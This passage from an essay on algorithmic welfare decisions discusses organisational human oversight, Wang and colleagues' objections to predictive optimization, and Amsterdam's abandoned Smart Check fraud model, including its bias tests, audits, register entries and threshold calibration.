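All of these remedies need staff. Designers often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the software's decisions. In *Keeping the organization in the loop*, Herrmann (2025) argues that this fails unless managers do their part, an idea he developed with Sabine Pfeiffer.

The person in the loop has to understand what the software is doing, influence it, and consider afterwards whether the result was appropriate. Managers are responsible for a second loop around this one, in which they plan how people and software share the work, allow and encourage staff to reject results, arrange for changes to the software, and watch for changes outside it.

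Herrmann breaks the exchange between the two loops into seven parts. At the benefits agency they might look like this:

- Managers set out who may lift or suspend a flag, and when.
- They give caseworkers time and training for this, and protect those who use the power.
- The housing office hears about a lifted flag that affects its own payments.
- Someone tells the team when the law or the income form changes.
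- A supervisor checks whether the caseworkers' corrections were reasonable.
- Repeated corrections lead the developers to change the software, and they tell caseworkers what they changed.
- Caseworkers form their own view of a file before they see the score, so the daily routine itself supports oversight.

Several of these requirements also appear in the EDPS checklist. Herrmann adds the idea of a continuing exchange in which managers set rules, staff interpret them in practice, and the rules change as a result.

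The concept grew out of research on predictive maintenance, where software forecasts which factory machines need repair. A breakdown there reveals a missed warning, but a benefits agency gets no such signal when a recipient gives up her claim, so it would have to create its own feedback, for example by investigating random files. Herrmann also says that nobody can assume staff are willing to oversee AI, and that how to motivate them still needs research.

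### Deciding whether to automate at all

Institutions often buy the software to save money, but reviewers, appeals and compensation all add costs. If 3,000 flagged recipients appealed and each appeal took four hours, the agency would need about seven more full-time staff. This conflict is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise against predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions.

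The other objections are that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, that the data often measure the wrong thing, that the population differs from the one in the training data, that people's lives are hard to predict, that technical fixes leave differences between groups in place, and that people adapt to whatever the system rewards. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents and chose eight systems to examine closely, including tools for bail, hiring, credit and child protection. They found concrete or partial evidence for every objection in every system.

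Like Green, they want whoever uses such a system to justify it first, so that critics no longer have to prove each new one harmful. They think an organisation that cannot give a satisfactory justification should abandon its plan. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, similarly want developers to ask whether a system's predictions would be valid before deciding to build it.

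Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. Teenagers in wealthy neighbourhoods score well, so families move there to get their children a licence, and people can't plan ahead because they don't know who will qualify. An age limit is cruder, but everyone can understand it and it applies equally to all.

The strength of the case varies with the use. Wang and colleagues demand more justification when the consequence is severe, when it is a burden rather than an opportunity, and when people cannot go elsewhere. All three conditions apply to the benefits agency's software. Strictly, though, the software falls outside their definition, because it estimates whether someone has already committed fraud. Investigators can check that, so the objection that the future is hard to predict has less force here than the objections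 about bad data and difficult appeals.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues suggest simple categories or partial lotteries for some decisions. If the agency drew 6,500 files at random, it would not single anyone out unfairly, but it would find about 130 frauds instead of 1,600. Some predictive tools also work. The eight systems Wang and colleagues discuss include a child protection score, and the randomised trial described earlier found that access to a similar score reduced children's injuries.

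It therefore seems reasonable to put the burden of justification on the deployer without presuming the outcome. The paper's published abstract is also milder than the 2023 draft, which called the whole category presumptively illegitimate. In the later version, Wang and colleagues argue that the category fails on its own terms.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to provide such a justification by experiment. The Pulitzer Center published an investigation in which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened from the city's code and data. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been selecting them, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to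 125 people from debt collection.

The city followed nearly all the usual advice. People could read the model, which used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved.

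The Participation Council, a 15-member body that included benefit recipients and their advocates, gave feedback that led the city to use fewer facts. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city carried on.

To test the model, investigators rechecked recent applications that it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

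| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Its developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, among applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality. This almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, and the model disadvantaged full-time parents more than before.

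The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Chance could explain part of this reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, the gap would be 22%, but the difference of 16 people would be only about 1.3 times its standard error. The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he could not justify continuing with a biased system. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

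Stopping did not make the process fair, because caseworkers now make the selection again, and the city's own tests had found that they wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

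### Audits and public registers

Outsiders know all this because Amsterdam gave them access. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual files, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. This is a promising way to audit a public system without exposing applicants. Rotterdam and the French social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their models for bias.

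The journalists still had to trust the city's figures. When the city reran parts of the analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings. An auditor with direct, confidential access could have checked more. Alfrink and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries for this. They are sceptical of certificates because participation is usually voluntary and the certifiers are usually businesses.

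The timing of an audit also matters. Experts approved Smart Check before the live pilot exposed its faults. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt when it was already live, but mainly checked whether it followed its rules. A useful audit needs results from real cases, and someone must have a duty to act on the audit.

A public register serves the simpler purpose of letting people discover that a system exists. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the national register before the pilot. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the data, the purpose and the steps at which staff intervene, and marks the system as out of use. Yet the city's description still presents the model as better than staff at selecting applications and fairer to almost all groups, and it omits the pilot's results. Its dates for the pilot also differ from those given by Lighthouse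 Reports.

A reader of the entry would conclude that Amsterdam had abandoned a successful system. Registers would be more informative if organisations had to record test results and the reason for ending a system, and if someone other than the deployer checked the entries.

### When procedure becomes a formality

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, thought that careful procedures had distracted the city from how bad the idea was. He told the reporters that the city had a bias test, a human rights assessment and measures against automation bias, and went ahead with something it should never have tried. This resembles Green's objection that human oversight makes faulty software look acceptable. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that the many protocols hid political questions, such as what kind of profiling is justified. The city did not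 tell the council about the project until the month it had planned to start the pilot.

Alfrink and colleagues warn that consultation can also become "participation theater", in which an organisation asks people once and then does what it had already planned. The Participation Council got some variables removed, but had no power over whether the project went ahead. In a letter of October 2023, the municipality still called a ban on algorithms unnecessary and relied on a framework of controls to manage the risks (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

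But Smart Check is also evidence against the objection. Before the pilot, the city required the model to be unbiased and to perform better than caseworkers. The model failed on both counts, and the city stopped the project. In the childcare scandal, ministries received warnings for six years without calling a halt. A procedure is more than a formality if the organisation specifies in advance what result would end the project, and gives the decision to someone who has little to lose by ending it.

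That still leaves de Zwart's question of whether the city should have started. A pilot can show how often a model is wrong, but not whether a city should be allowed to rank its poorest residents by how suspicious they seem. Elected councillors could have debated that in 2019, before anyone had spent years on the project.

### When changing the software is the better remedy

A technical remedy is sometimes better than an institutional one. For example, scanning each letter and having the software read the postmark would be cheaper and more dependable than training every caseworker to check envelopes.

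One of Smart Check's faults also had a simple technical remedy. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had been flagging only about 7%. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If a score meant what it appears to mean, a case at that threshold had odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, of deserving investigation in training data split evenly between the two kinds of case. If only 7% of real applications deserved it, the odds would shrink in proportion:

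1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096

These odds correspond to a probability of about 9%. To be 56% sure about a real application, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the excess flags. More training or a better appeals process would have left investigators with just as many needless cases.

A higher threshold might not have removed the bias, but developers can measure a model's bias, change the model and rerun it on the same files within a day. Changing the habits of a whole department takes much longer, and a city may never measure them. An agency that rejects a biased model should apply the same tests to the staff who replace it.

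An institution can also do more good with software by giving it a different job. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system would make mistakes too, but most would result in an unnecessary letter.
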